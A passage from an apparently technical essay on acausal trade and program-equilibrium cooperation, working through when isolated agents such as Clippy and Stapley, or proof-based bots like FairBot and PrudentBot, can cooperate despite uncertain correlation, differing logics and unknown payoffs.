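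Raising e makes the program more forgiving and can repair the equilibrium. With 5 per cent errors, d is (1 − e) × 0.9, so it falls to exactly 1/3 when e is about 0.63. Every program, including a copy of this one, then earns about 1.94 against it, so neither player can gain by switching. Two copies cooperate 97 per cent of the time. But a slightly lower e would make CooperateBot the best reply, and a slightly higher one would make it DefectBot. To choose the right value, both players would have to know the payoffs and the error rate precisely.

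In this example, errors are equally likely whichever action the opponent takes. An isolated agent's errors would follow a different pattern. Let a be the probability that a simulation shows cooperation when the counterpart cooperates, and b the probability that it shows cooperation when the counterpart defects. Then

d = (1 − e)(a − b)

With errors of 5 per cent in both directions, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. But if Clippy can simulate only a typical agent in Stapley's position, and nothing connects Stapley's choice with what Clippy already knows, a and b are equal and Stapley's d is 0, however detailed the simulation is.

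## Whether cooperation survives a range of possible counterparts

Clippy has no direct evidence that Stapley exists, so it can only assign probabilities to the kinds of agent that might exist elsewhere. Some of these agents may respond to what agents like Clippy do, and others may not. Clippy never learns which agent it is dealing with, so it has to choose one action for all of them and cannot cooperate with only the responsive ones.

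### A mixed population

Suppose that a share s of the possible counterparts respond to the player's policy. Each of these tries to work out whether the player will cooperate, gets the right answer with probability a, and cooperates if it expects cooperation. It might get there by predicting the player or by reasoning in the same way. The remaining counterparts act without regard to the player, and a fraction c of them cooperate. Then

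p = sa + (1 − s)c

q = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)c

The terms containing c cancel when we subtract, which leaves

d = s(2a − 1)

With the standard payoffs, cooperating is better when this is above 1/3. The table shows how large the responsive share has to be.

| Accuracy (a) | Responsive share (s) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 83% |
| 2/3 or less | No share is enough |

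Cooperation with a single predictor already required an accuracy of at least 2/3. The required accuracy is higher when some counterparts don't respond, because d is the share that respond multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). If 80 per cent of counterparts respond and they are right 80 per cent of the time, d is 0.48, which is above the required 1/3. If both figures are 70 per cent, d is 0.28, which is too low.

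Unconditional cooperators do not change the condition. Take s = 0.6 and a = 0.8, so that d is 0.36. If all the unresponsive counterparts defect, cooperating is worth 0.44 and defecting 0.36. If they all cooperate, the two figures rise to 1.64 and 1.56. The advantage of cooperating is 0.08 in both cases.

A counterpart that doesn't exist affects the calculation the same way as one that always defects, since the player gets nothing from either. If w is the probability that the counterpart exists, d becomes ws(2a − 1). With s = 0.8 and a = 0.9, d is 0.64 when the counterpart is certain to exist, but falls to 0.32, just below the threshold, when w is 0.5.

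### Counterparts that want the opposite

Some agents might punish what others reward. *Reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage* describes TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if it can tell that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against such programs, so no program can do as well as possible against both. For any program a player might favour, some possible opponent defects against it but cooperates with a different program.

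The essay *Who's afraid of acausal trades* treats acausal trade as a bet, in which an agent gives up less when it is less sure of a return. Its example is a vanished civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places. If the civilisation's descendants would give fifty dollars to a charity in return for an apple in the right spot, placing one could be a good bet even for someone unsure that the descendants exist. One commenter replied that other civilisations might hate having apples there and fund something terrible in response. Another compared the problem to Pascal's wager, which overlooks rival gods who might demand incompatible things.

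If a share t of counterparts respond in reverse, with the same accuracy as the others, then

d = (s − t)(2a − 1)

This is 0 when s and t are equal, however accurate everyone is. The objection is persuasive for apples, since there is no obvious reason to expect distant agents who like apples in a given place to outnumber those who dislike them. It is weaker for actions that help almost any agent, such as leaving others' resources alone, where s might well be much larger than t.

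The first commenter also argued that there are far too many possible agents for even a superintelligence to model individually. An agent would therefore have to reason about broad classes of counterpart. If fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ civilisations care about the apple, thinking about them at all may use more resources than the trade would return.

### Separate rooms and the double decrease

In Armstrong's model, each of N rooms contains an agent with a certain probability. Each agent has its own utility function and acts only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to increase another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong considers only finite numbers of agents and assumes that a fair deal gives both sides the same benefit.

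Unlike players in the standard game, these agents can choose how much to help. With two agents, each gives up little utility when it starts helping the other, then steadily more. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, it gives up x of its own per further unit, so providing x takes x²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist and each provides x, each gains x − x²/2. This is largest at x = 1, where each gives up 1/2, receives 1, and is 1/2 better off.

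Now suppose that each agent thinks the other exists with probability w. Each still pays the full cost of x, but expects to receive only wx, so its expected gain is

wx − x²/2

The best value of x is now w, and the gain is w²/2. If w is 1/2, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it was, and if w is 1/10, the gain is 1/200. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". When a partner is half as likely to exist, an agent expects half as much from any given offer, and both agents also halve what they offer.

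This is less severe than the standard game, in which cooperation stops altogether once d falls to 1/3. In Armstrong's example, some trade is worthwhile at any positive probability, because an agent gives up almost nothing by doing the first small favour.

### What shrinks the network

Armstrong thinks of acausal traders as a network. He expects that anything that removes members also makes the remaining members contribute less, and he gives several reasons why the network might be small.

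In his series *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong points out that distant agents know about one another at most statistically, so an agent of a rare kind cannot tell the others that it exists and is worth trading with.

An agent's own existence gives it evidence that agents of other kinds lack. Suppose its kind makes up either one in ten of all agents or one in a million, and every agent starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the agent treats itself as a random draw from all agents, finding that it is of this kind makes it almost certain that the share is one in ten. Agents of other kinds will still put the expected share at just under 5 per cent. Only others of its own kind share its higher estimate, so Armstrong expects it to trade mainly with them.

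Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that all humans have the same values and that one of them will decide how to use everyone's resources. By coincidence, the person chosen makes decisions in a way unconnected to how other humans make theirs. Distant agents base their expectations of humanity on typical humans, so this person can defect without changing what humanity receives. A community can't plan to exploit this, because a planned choice would no longer be a surprise. But Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and their values are different enough.

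Agents may also have incompatible ways of making decisions. Even two willing traders may use different standards of fairness, and *Acausal Trade* notes that any such difficulty shrinks the network. These agents count toward the unresponsive share of the mixed population, even though each would cooperate with a partner of its own kind.

Finally, some agents may have designers who don't want them to trade. Armstrong's method for breaking acausal trade is meant for this case, though it works only between agents that will never interact. A random event determines whether an agent is switched on, and the designers reward it only for the extra utility that results from its being on. Distant agents cannot observe the event, so they would offer the same help either way. The agent may receive that help, but it isn't rewarded for it, so it has no reason to give anything in return.

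The method also fails if the agent suspects that it is in a simulation, since whoever runs the simulation could see whether the agent was on and reward it accordingly. Armstrong proposes making the agent care less about worlds that depart from the known laws of physics, though it would then make worse decisions if it is in such a world. He later wondered whether publishing the method had reduced acausal trade, since agents who expect fewer partners will offer less. A reply suggested that the effect would be small and that a better understanding of other agents might even increase trade.

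### Very large numbers of possible agents

Armstrong notes that the number of potential agents may be enormous, which could offset all these obstacles. To extend his two-agent example, suppose an agent has n possible partners, each existing with probability w, and the cost of helping each one is separate. Its total expected net gain is nw²/2. If w is 0.01, each possible partner adds only 0.00005 to this gain, but 10,000 of them add 0.5, as much as one partner that certainly exists. The agent's total cost is 0.5, and it expects to receive 1 from the roughly 100 partners that exist.

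The number of possible partners has this effect only because small favours require little of the agent doing them. In the standard game, an agent gives up 1 to do a favour and gains 3 if the partner returns it, so a partner that exists with probability 0.01 returns at most 0.03 on average. An agent that did a favour for each of 10,000 such partners would expect to lose 9,700. To benefit from the number of partners, it would need an action that helped many of them at once. Armstrong notes that when one action can serve several agents' goals, the gains grow faster than the size of the network, and for the same reason they shrink faster when the network does.

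*ECL potential objections and FAQ* defends evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) on similar grounds. Critics worry that ECL relies, like Pascal's wager, on a tiny chance of a huge effect. The reply is that small influences on many agents can add up to a large and nearly certain one. In an example from Oesterheld, a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls.

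The reply depends on the influences being at least partly independent. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of influencing everyone and will otherwise influence no one, the expected number influenced is the same, but the agent will almost certainly have no effect. The FAQ considers this all-or-nothing case unlikely unless someone is very confident in causal decision theory. But all the influences might also depend on a single doubtful assumption, such as that distant minds reason about dilemmas in anything like the way humans do, and they could then be much more strongly correlated than the balls.

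The FAQ also allows that agents may fall into clusters, with influence only over others in the same cluster, and that influence may run in one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. The FAQ concludes that Alice should help Charlie, who influences her. If everyone helps the agent that influences them, Bob helps Alice, and her decision to follow this rule is evidence that he follows it too. If everyone instead helped the agent they influence, Bob would help Charlie, and Alice would gain nothing from her influence over Bob.

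### Many players and many types

Armstrong's calculation leaves out agents elsewhere who share the trader's own values. Treutlein's model includes them. There are n players in separate universes, and everyone follows a plan that assigns an action to each type of player. For a player of type t, the expected utility of the plan is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ Pr(t′ | t) u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for one of type t. Pr(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player being of type t′, and the sum runs over all types, including t itself. The first term is the utility the player produces for itself, and the second is the utility it expects from all the other players.

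The formula simplifies by assuming that each player's utility is a sum of contributions from the separate universes, and that only a player's type matters, not which universe it lives in. The first assumption fits someone who wants to maximize total well-being but excludes someone who cares about average well-being.

We can apply the formula to a world that contains only Clippies and Stapleys with the standard payoffs. Let b be Clippy's probability that any other agent is a Stapley. If both types switch from defecting to cooperating, every Stapley produces 3 more for Clippy's goal. But every other Clippy produces 1 less, because it is now making staples. Including Clippy's own sacrifice, the change in its expected utility is

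−1 + (n − 1)(3b − (1 − b)) = −1 + (n − 1)(4b − 1)

With only two agents, the plan benefits Clippy if b is above 1/2. As the number of agents grows, Clippy's sacrifice becomes negligible and the threshold falls towards 1/4, but never below it, because a larger universe contains more Clippies as well as more Stapleys. Adding agents therefore cannot make the trade worthwhile if too few of them want something different.

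Treutlein also considers agents that don't reason like the player at all. Their actions are independent of the player's, so they drop out of the comparison between cooperating and defecting. Suppose Clippy's decision is evidence about a share s₁ of the other Clippies and a share s₂ of the Stapleys, and that these agents make the same choice as Clippy. With very many agents, cooperating is better if

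3b × s₂ > (1 − b) × s₁

If the two types are equally common, s₂ has to be more than a third of s₁, so cooperation would be worthwhile even if both shares were one in a thousand. In the mixed population described earlier, the responsive share had to be above 1/3 at minimum. The requirements differ because a player facing one counterpart accepts a sure loss for an uncertain gain, while in a large universe almost all of both the loss and the gain comes through other agents that reason like the player. Doubt therefore cancels if it applies equally to both types, but not if it applies mainly to agents with different values, which Treutlein gives as a possible reason for the balance to shift against trade.

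The advantage of having many players also depends on there being relatively few types. If there are about as many types as players, the expected number of players of any given type stays small however large n becomes. Treutlein notes that the situation may then resemble one with only a few players, as one would also expect from Armstrong's worry about unusual agents.

### How quickly the gains fall

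Treutlein then lets agents divide their resources between two types' goals. The types are equally common, but each believes that other players are more likely to be of its own type. Let b again be the probability that a player gives to another player's being of the other type. Suppose that resources have square-root returns, so that four times the resources produce twice the utility, and that every agent spends a fraction f of its resources on the other type's goal. With one unit of resources per agent and a large n, a player expects each other agent to produce

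(1 − b)√(1 − f) + b√f

Without trade, f is 0 and this is 1 − b. The best value of f gives √((1 − b)² + b²), so the proportional gain from trade is

√((1 − b)² + b²) / (1 − b) − 1

(Treutlein's printed version has r in the denominator where the text requires p, the belief in one's own type, which is 1 − b here.)

With b = 1/4, each agent spends 10 per cent of its resources on the other type and the gain is about 5 per cent. With b = 1/10, each spends 1.2 per cent and the gain is 0.6 per cent. For small b, the gain is roughly half the square of b/(1 − b). This is Armstrong's w²/2 with w replaced by the ratio of the two beliefs.

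The decline is much slower if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Treutlein takes this case from Drexler's "Paretotopia", the idea that when resources are vast, reaching a deal matters far more than getting a larger share of it. Each agent now spends a fraction b of its resources on the other type. The table shows the gain from trade as a percentage of what a player could expect without trade.

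| Belief in the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic, 10⁹ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

If utility is logarithmic in resources, an agent with a billion units can give away a tenth of them and lose only about half a per cent of the utility it produces for itself. The other type receives 100 million units, which gives almost as much utility as a billion. The double decrease therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, and a civilisation with enormous resources and nearly satiated goals might avoid most of it.

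These gains fall because the two types disagree about who else exists. A rare type can still do well from trade if everyone agrees on how common it is. In another of Treutlein's examples with square-root returns, both types believe that three quarters of other players are of type 1 and one quarter of type 2. Trade raises type 1's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to about 0.39, a gain of 23 per cent for the common type and 56 per cent for the rare one.

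### If agents do not share a prior

In these examples, players' beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. Before that, they agree on the probability of each combination of types, and all know that they agree. Treutlein calls this common prior a starting point and is unsure how much of the analysis would hold without it.

A common prior makes agents' beliefs consistent with one another. If Clippies and Stapleys are equally common and a Clippy assigns probability 1/4 to another agent being a Stapley, then a Stapley must assign probability 1/4 to another agent being a Clippy. Each can therefore work out the other's belief from its own and know how much the other will offer.

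One of Armstrong's two agents can lose by trading if it wrongly assumes that the other shares its estimate of the probability that its counterpart exists. Suppose the first thinks the second exists with probability 0.5, while the second thinks the first exists with probability only 0.1. Each assumes that the other shares its estimate, so the first offers 0.5 and the second offers 0.1. The first gives up 0.125 to make its offer. By its own estimate of whether the second exists, it should expect to receive only 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so it loses 0.075 on average.

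If the first agent knew how sceptical the second was, trade could continue on a smaller scale. With both offering 0.1, the first would expect to gain 0.045 and the second 0.005. But the first would need to know the second's beliefs as well as the probability that the second exists, and the second would need to know that the first knew this. Connected agents could tell each other their estimates.

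Distant agents may have similar priors, since they may observe the same laws of physics and draw similar conclusions about how often life and intelligence arise. However, these conclusions depend heavily on judgments such as how to count observers or weigh rival theories of the universe, and even well-informed people on Earth have no agreed method for making them. Treutlein suggests relaxing the assumption of a common prior by giving each player its own prior, or by requiring only that players think it sufficiently probable that the others share their beliefs. He expects that doing without a common prior could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail completely.

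### Partners who do not exist

A trader who bets on a possible partner may lose because the partner doesn't exist. The calculations above already include this risk, which the trader accepts for the chance of a gain. A more radical proposal is that agents should honour a deal among all possible agents, each weighted by how probable it was before anything existed, even if they know that some of these agents never came into being.

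Armstrong rejects this proposal in *Acausal Trade*, arguing that an existing agent gains nothing from it. He compares it to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks a player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player a large sum, but only if the player would have paid on tails. A player who hears of the offer before the toss has reason to commit to paying, but one who first hears of it after the coin lands tails can only lose by paying.

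An agent that could have had different values is always in the second position. Before it existed, it might have agreed to serve those other values in exchange for the same promise, but it wasn't there to agree. Armstrong compares such a deal to insurance against never existing, which always comes too late. He allows that an agent may have reason to agree if it could be a simulation run before the real agent exists, or if a large network of other agents will enforce the deal. He also allows an exception if every possible world is real, because the agents assumed not to exist then do exist somewhere, and the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

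An agent that trades only with partners it thinks may exist can still be badly wrong about how likely they are. Suppose that in Armstrong's example every agent puts the probability at w, but partners really exist with frequency v. Each agent that exists pays w²/2 and receives w whenever it has a partner, so its average gain is

vw − w²/2 = w(v − w/2)

This is negative if w is more than twice v, so agents that overestimate their partners by more than a factor of two do worse than if they hadn't traded. For example, agents that estimate 0.5 when the true figure is 0.2 lose 0.025 on average. Agents that underestimate their partners gain less than they could have. If they estimate 0.2 when the true figure is 0.5, they gain 0.08 instead of 0.125. Armstrong warns that the other agents exist only in the trader's head, where its own biases can shape them.

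## Whether cooperation survives when agents reason in different logics

Clippy may be right that Stapley exists and wants to trade, but wrong about how Stapley reasons. The proof that two FairBots cooperate assumes that both search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), but isolated agents have had no chance to agree on a proof system. *AI cooperation in practice*, an early forum discussion of such programs, notes that the two agents could be as different as "a human-created AI versus an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI".

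The "common formal system" that FairBots need consists of a core of axioms that both accept and a shared way of stating what each agent does, so that "Stapley cooperates" means the same in Clippy's system as in Stapley's. Their other axioms can differ. The shared way of stating actions is usually the easier requirement to meet. Barasz and colleagues note that the programs can number their formulas differently, and an agent that works in set theory can translate statements about arithmetic, since set theory can define the whole numbers.

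### Two FairBots with different axioms

Suppose FairBot S searches for proofs in system S, and FairBot T searches in a different system, T. Let A be the statement that FairBot S cooperates with FairBot T, and B the statement that FairBot T cooperates with FairBot S. We write □ₛP for "P has a proof in S", and similarly for other systems.

Now suppose there is a core system U, at least as strong as PA, which can prove how both programs work and can also prove that S and T each extend it, meaning that they prove everything U proves. Then U proves each of these lines:

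1. □ₛB → A. FairBot S cooperates if S proves that FairBot T does.
2. □ₜA → B. FairBot T cooperates if T proves that FairBot S does.
3. □ᵤ(A and B) → (□ᵤA and □ᵤB). A proof in U that both cooperate yields a proof in U about each.
4. □ᵤB → □ₛB, and □ᵤA → □ₜA. Both systems extend U.
5. □ᵤ(A and B) → (A and B). This combines the first four lines.
6. A and B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem, applied in U.

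S proves B because U does, so FairBot S finds a proof of B and cooperates. FairBot T likewise finds a proof of A and cooperates. Line 4 is the only addition to the single-system proof.

Barasz and colleagues state this condition in a remark and give an extreme example. One FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which serves as the core. The programs cooperate because no step of the argument depends on whether PA is consistent.

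As in the single-system proof, FairBot S has to learn line 2 from the other program's code. The second half of line 4 also depends on that code, because FairBot T's axioms must include the core. An isolated agent would therefore have to guess which arguments its counterpart accepts, as well as whether it acts on them.

U has to prove line 2, so its truth alone isn't enough. For example, the simplest version of a program that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA is consistent but cannot prove it, so PA cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone. An ordinary FairBot therefore defects against WaitFairBot, and WaitFairBot also defects. Two copies of WaitFairBot defect against each other too, although they have the same axioms and code.

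### False axioms

FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on its proof system being sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. Two FairBots can cooperate without soundness. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent is unsound, but a FairBot that uses it can still cooperate with one that uses PA+1.

The FairBot that uses the unsound system is easy to exploit, though. A program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will always defect, because PA proves no such thing. But the unsound system has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, which means that PA proves 0 = 1, so the system proves that the program will cooperate. The FairBot acts on this proof and cooperates, getting −1 while the program gets 3. A distant civilisation with one false belief about arithmetic could therefore trade reliably with honest partners but still be easily exploited by others.

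### Groups with several systems

*Modal fixpoint cooperation without Loeb's theorem* applies the idea of a core to groups, using three agents that each have their own extension of PA. An argument is acceptable to the group if all three systems can prove its conclusion. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves that if there is a group-acceptable argument that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will cooperate.

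If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate. This conditional is the premise of Payor's lemma, with "everyone cooperates" as x, so by the lemma all three agents cooperate. A proof that first proved Löb's theorem would be about three times as long.

The core here is whatever the agents' systems have in common, so nobody has to choose it. It can include more than PA. If one agent assumes P and another assumes Q, both accept "P or Q". Adding agents can only shrink the core, but it always includes PA as long as every agent's system extends PA.

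One reader of the post noticed that an agent would also cooperate if it proved that no group-acceptable argument existed, because an if-then statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. That would be a strange reason to cooperate, but by Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that such an argument doesn't exist.

### Why PrudentBot rejects some FairBots

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that a program needs some test of this kind to cooperate with FairBot and still exploit CooperateBot. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot and bases its choice only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate in both cases. It must therefore cooperate with CooperateBot too,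 and miss the chance to get 3 by defecting.

A FairBot that searches in PA passes the second test, because PA+1 has the axiom about PA's consistency that the test needs. A Löbian argument like the one above then leads both programs to cooperate. Now let the FairBot search in PA+1 instead:

1. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA+1 proves that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA+1 proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent.
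3. To prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

PrudentBot finds no proof that the FairBot would defect against DefectBot, so it defects. The FairBot therefore finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates and defects too, so both get 0 instead of 2. The FairBot would in fact defect against DefectBot, and it fails PrudentBot's test only because its logic is too strong for PrudentBot to prove consistent.

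The obstacle is a claim about consistency, which can arise even if all the programs use the same axioms. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Proving that this program defects against DefectBot also requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot defects against it too.

Barasz and colleagues recommend running the second test in a much stronger system, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If PrudentBot runs its second test in PA+m, it cooperates with a FairBot that searches in PA+n exactly when m is greater than n. With m = 100, it cooperates with FairBots that search in systems up to PA+99. But no finite m is high enough for every FairBot, and an agent that couldn't read its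 counterpart's code wouldn't know how large m had to be.

Two PrudentBots can fail to cooperate in the same way. If one uses PA and PA+1 for its two tests and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2, they defect, because the first program's second test would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency.

PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with FairBots whose logic is too strong, but a FairBot's logic can also be too weak for a partner. In *Yet More Modal Combat*, another forum discussion, a commenter analyses EsotericBot, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation can't be proved in some weak system W. For a FairBot to cooperate with EsotericBot, its own system has to prove that W lacks a certain proof, and therefore that W is consistent. EsotericBot doesn't cooperate with FairBots whose systems are too weak to prove this.

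### DupocBot against CupodBot

Two programs with identical axioms may fail to cooperate even if both would accept cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, but DupocBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

If we ignore limits on proof length, the reason is again that PA cannot prove its own consistency. To cooperate, FairBot needs a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which amounts to a proof that CupodBot's search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in PA that PA fails to prove something would also prove that PA is consistent. FairBot therefore finds no proof. To defect, CupodBot needs a proof that FairBot's search fails, and it finds none for the same reason. Both programs fall back on their defaults, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

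This argument doesn't carry over to programs with length limits. A proof in PA can show that a limited search fails by checking every text up to the limit, and though that proof is much longer than the limit, a shorter one might exist. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would still defect and CupodBot cooperate. They considered arguing that the programs are mirror images, but the words for "cooperate" and "defect" are not interchangeable inside an ordinary proof checker.

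Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by constructing a proof system in which the two words are interchangeable. In this system, "cooperate" and "defect" stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but no axiom settles which is which. The proof then runs:

1. Swapping the two words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping them throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and the reverse.
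3. Each program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so when the two meet, they take opposite actions.
4. If DupocBot were the one to cooperate, it would have proved that a defector cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
5. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the length limit.

The theorem covers this particular system. In a system that treats the two words differently, a proof and its swapped version could have different lengths, and the first step would fail.

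A difference in logic can help these two programs cooperate. Suppose proofs have no length limit, CupodBot searches in PA, and FairBot searches in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If PA proved that FairBot defects, it would prove that PA+1 lacks a certain proof, and therefore that PA+1 is consistent. PA would then also prove its own consistency, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA+1, which has PA's consistency as an axiom, so PA+1 proves that CupodBot's search fails and that CupodBot cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates too. If CupodBot has the stronger system instead, the same reasoning with the actions swapped shows that both defect.

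| FairBot's system | CupodBot's system | FairBot | CupodBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | Defects | Cooperates | 3, −1 |
| PA+1 | PA | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| PA | PA+1 | Defects | Defects | 0, 0 |

One additional axiom can therefore raise CupodBot's payoff from −1 to 2 or from −1 to 0, depending on which program has it. FairBot does best when neither program has it. The actions depend on how the two logics compare, so describing each agent as "willing to cooperate" wouldn't be enough to predict them.

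### What length limits leave unsettled

Real programs can only search for proofs up to a certain length, and a proof that the search fails can be longer than that limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of up to k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so in a sound system no such proof exists. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

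Duclaux and colleagues trace several unsolved pairings to this difficulty. In one, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot fails. Nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove, within its own limit, that this search fails. If it can, both cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects.

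The underlying question is how long a proof must be to show that the system has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. Logicians know that the length must be at least some positive power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough.

PrudentBot is one of the programs affected. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version could exist with one length limit for both tests, and Duclaux and colleagues show that it does. But whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on the same question about proof lengths. PrudentBot's cooperation with other provers is secure only in the idealised setting, where it can move to a stronger system instead of just searching for longer.

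### Provers and simulators

Grounded simulation has no axioms, yet Oesterheld proved in 2022 that it cooperates with DupocBot and, under a condition, with PrudentBot. The Löbian argument for DupocBot runs entirely in DupocBot's proof system, so the simulator doesn't need to accept the proof or be able to read it.

The simulator uses random numbers, which are not part of PA, so Oesterheld treats them as an infinite string of bits that the program receives as an extra input. With a suitable value of e, the simulator cooperates outright if the first few bits are all 0. The prover needs to consider only two cases, strings that start with those 0s and strings that don't.

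Oesterheld also includes CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a simulator, that statement is true by the simulator's definition, so CIMCIC can prove it without Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs adjusting because the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so no sound system can prove that it always defects. Oesterheld's version instead requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Both programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − e. With e = 0.05 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot gets 2. If θ is raised to 0.99, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so PrudentBot gets 0.15 and the simulator gets −0.05.

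With that tolerance, a simulator can pass PrudentBot's second test more easily than a FairBot can. Running DefectBot produces a defection, and PA can prove this without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore accepts a partner that uses no logic, although it rejects a FairBot whose logic is slightly stronger than it expected. However, the simulator must run its opponent's code to the end, so any prover it faces must limit its search.

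### Agents without a proof system

An agent that cannot prove anything can still cooperate with one that can, if its own behaviour is easy to prove. For example, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which does no reasoning. An agent that cannot prove anything can also run its counterpart's code, as a simulator does. These theorems don't apply if neither agent can prove anything about the other or run its code. Two large neural networks might well be in this position.

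Critch and colleagues list what an agent would need if it reasoned without formal proof. It must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations, including how much effort they take. Critch and colleagues regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, because adding them to a reasoner that lacks them would make it better at deduction. They suggest that very general reasoners may therefore behave as the theorems predict.

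An agent can be able to reason about other agents' reasoning without using that ability to decide whether to cooperate. Most people can follow an argument about other people's arguments, but they don't act like DupocBot. Almost all the computer scientists Critch and colleagues questioned expected two copies of DupocBot to defect, so many of them might have defected in the same position.

Payor's lemma requires somewhat less than Löb's theorem. A commenter on *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Loeb's theorem* points out that the lemma uses only two properties of "provable". Anything the core proves must be provably provable, and anyone who can prove both P and "if P then Q" must be able to prove Q. Informal persuasion could replace proof if it had these properties, but it often lacks them. People sometimes accept the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, and Clippy cannot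 check that Stapley would accept every argument Clippy finds compelling.

Disagreement about axioms is probably a small part of the problem for isolated agents. Peano arithmetic assumes little, and it is hard to imagine a civilisation that can do engineering but rejects PA's rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers. It is much easier to imagine one that accepts those rules but doesn't use proofs to decide whether to cooperate.

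An agent that cannot identify such counterparts can lose the gains from cooperating with them. Suppose ten kinds of counterpart are equally likely, and that three of them would cooperate with a player exactly when it cooperates, while the other seven always defect. In a program game, a player whose program recognises the three compatible kinds would get 2 from each of them and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.6. An isolated agent has to treat all ten alike. It would average −0.1 by cooperating, so it does better to defect and get 0.

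## Whether agents can cooperate without knowing each other's payoffs

FairBot relies on its programmer to apply the label "cooperate" to an action the other player wants. If two programmers both apply it to a useless favour, their FairBots will still prove that both cooperate, and each player will lose 1. Clippy has no programmer who knows Stapley, so the two agents have to guess what each other values.

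### Help that misses its target

To see how much a wrong guess matters, we can adapt the standard payoffs. (This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.) Cooperating still costs 1, but it gives the other player 3 only with probability m, the chance that the help achieves something the other player values. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Cooperating is then worth 3mp − 1 and defecting is worth 3mq, so cooperating is better exactly when

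3md > 1

| Chance that help succeeds (m) | Dependence (d) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 or less | No value is enough |

Two agents that were certain to make the same choice would each get 3m − 1 by cooperating. If m is 0.3, that is −0.1, so cooperating isn't worthwhile even with perfect dependence. If 80 per cent of counterparts in a population respond to the player, and those who do are right about the player's choice 90 per cent of the time, d is 0.64 and m has to be above 0.52 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

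Misguided help can also harm the other player. If help takes 3 away from that player with probability h, the condition becomes 3(m − h)d > 1. With m = 0.6 and h = 0.2, d must be above 0.83 instead of 0.56. An agent can reduce this risk by choosing help that suits almost any goal, but such help may be worth less than 3 to a given recipient.

In Clippy's calculation, m is the chance that Stapley is right about paperclips. How well Clippy understands staples affects only what Stapley gains. Studying possible counterparts therefore improves Clippy's own prospects only if its effort is evidence that Stapley is making a similar effort.

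### What disclosure does for connected agents

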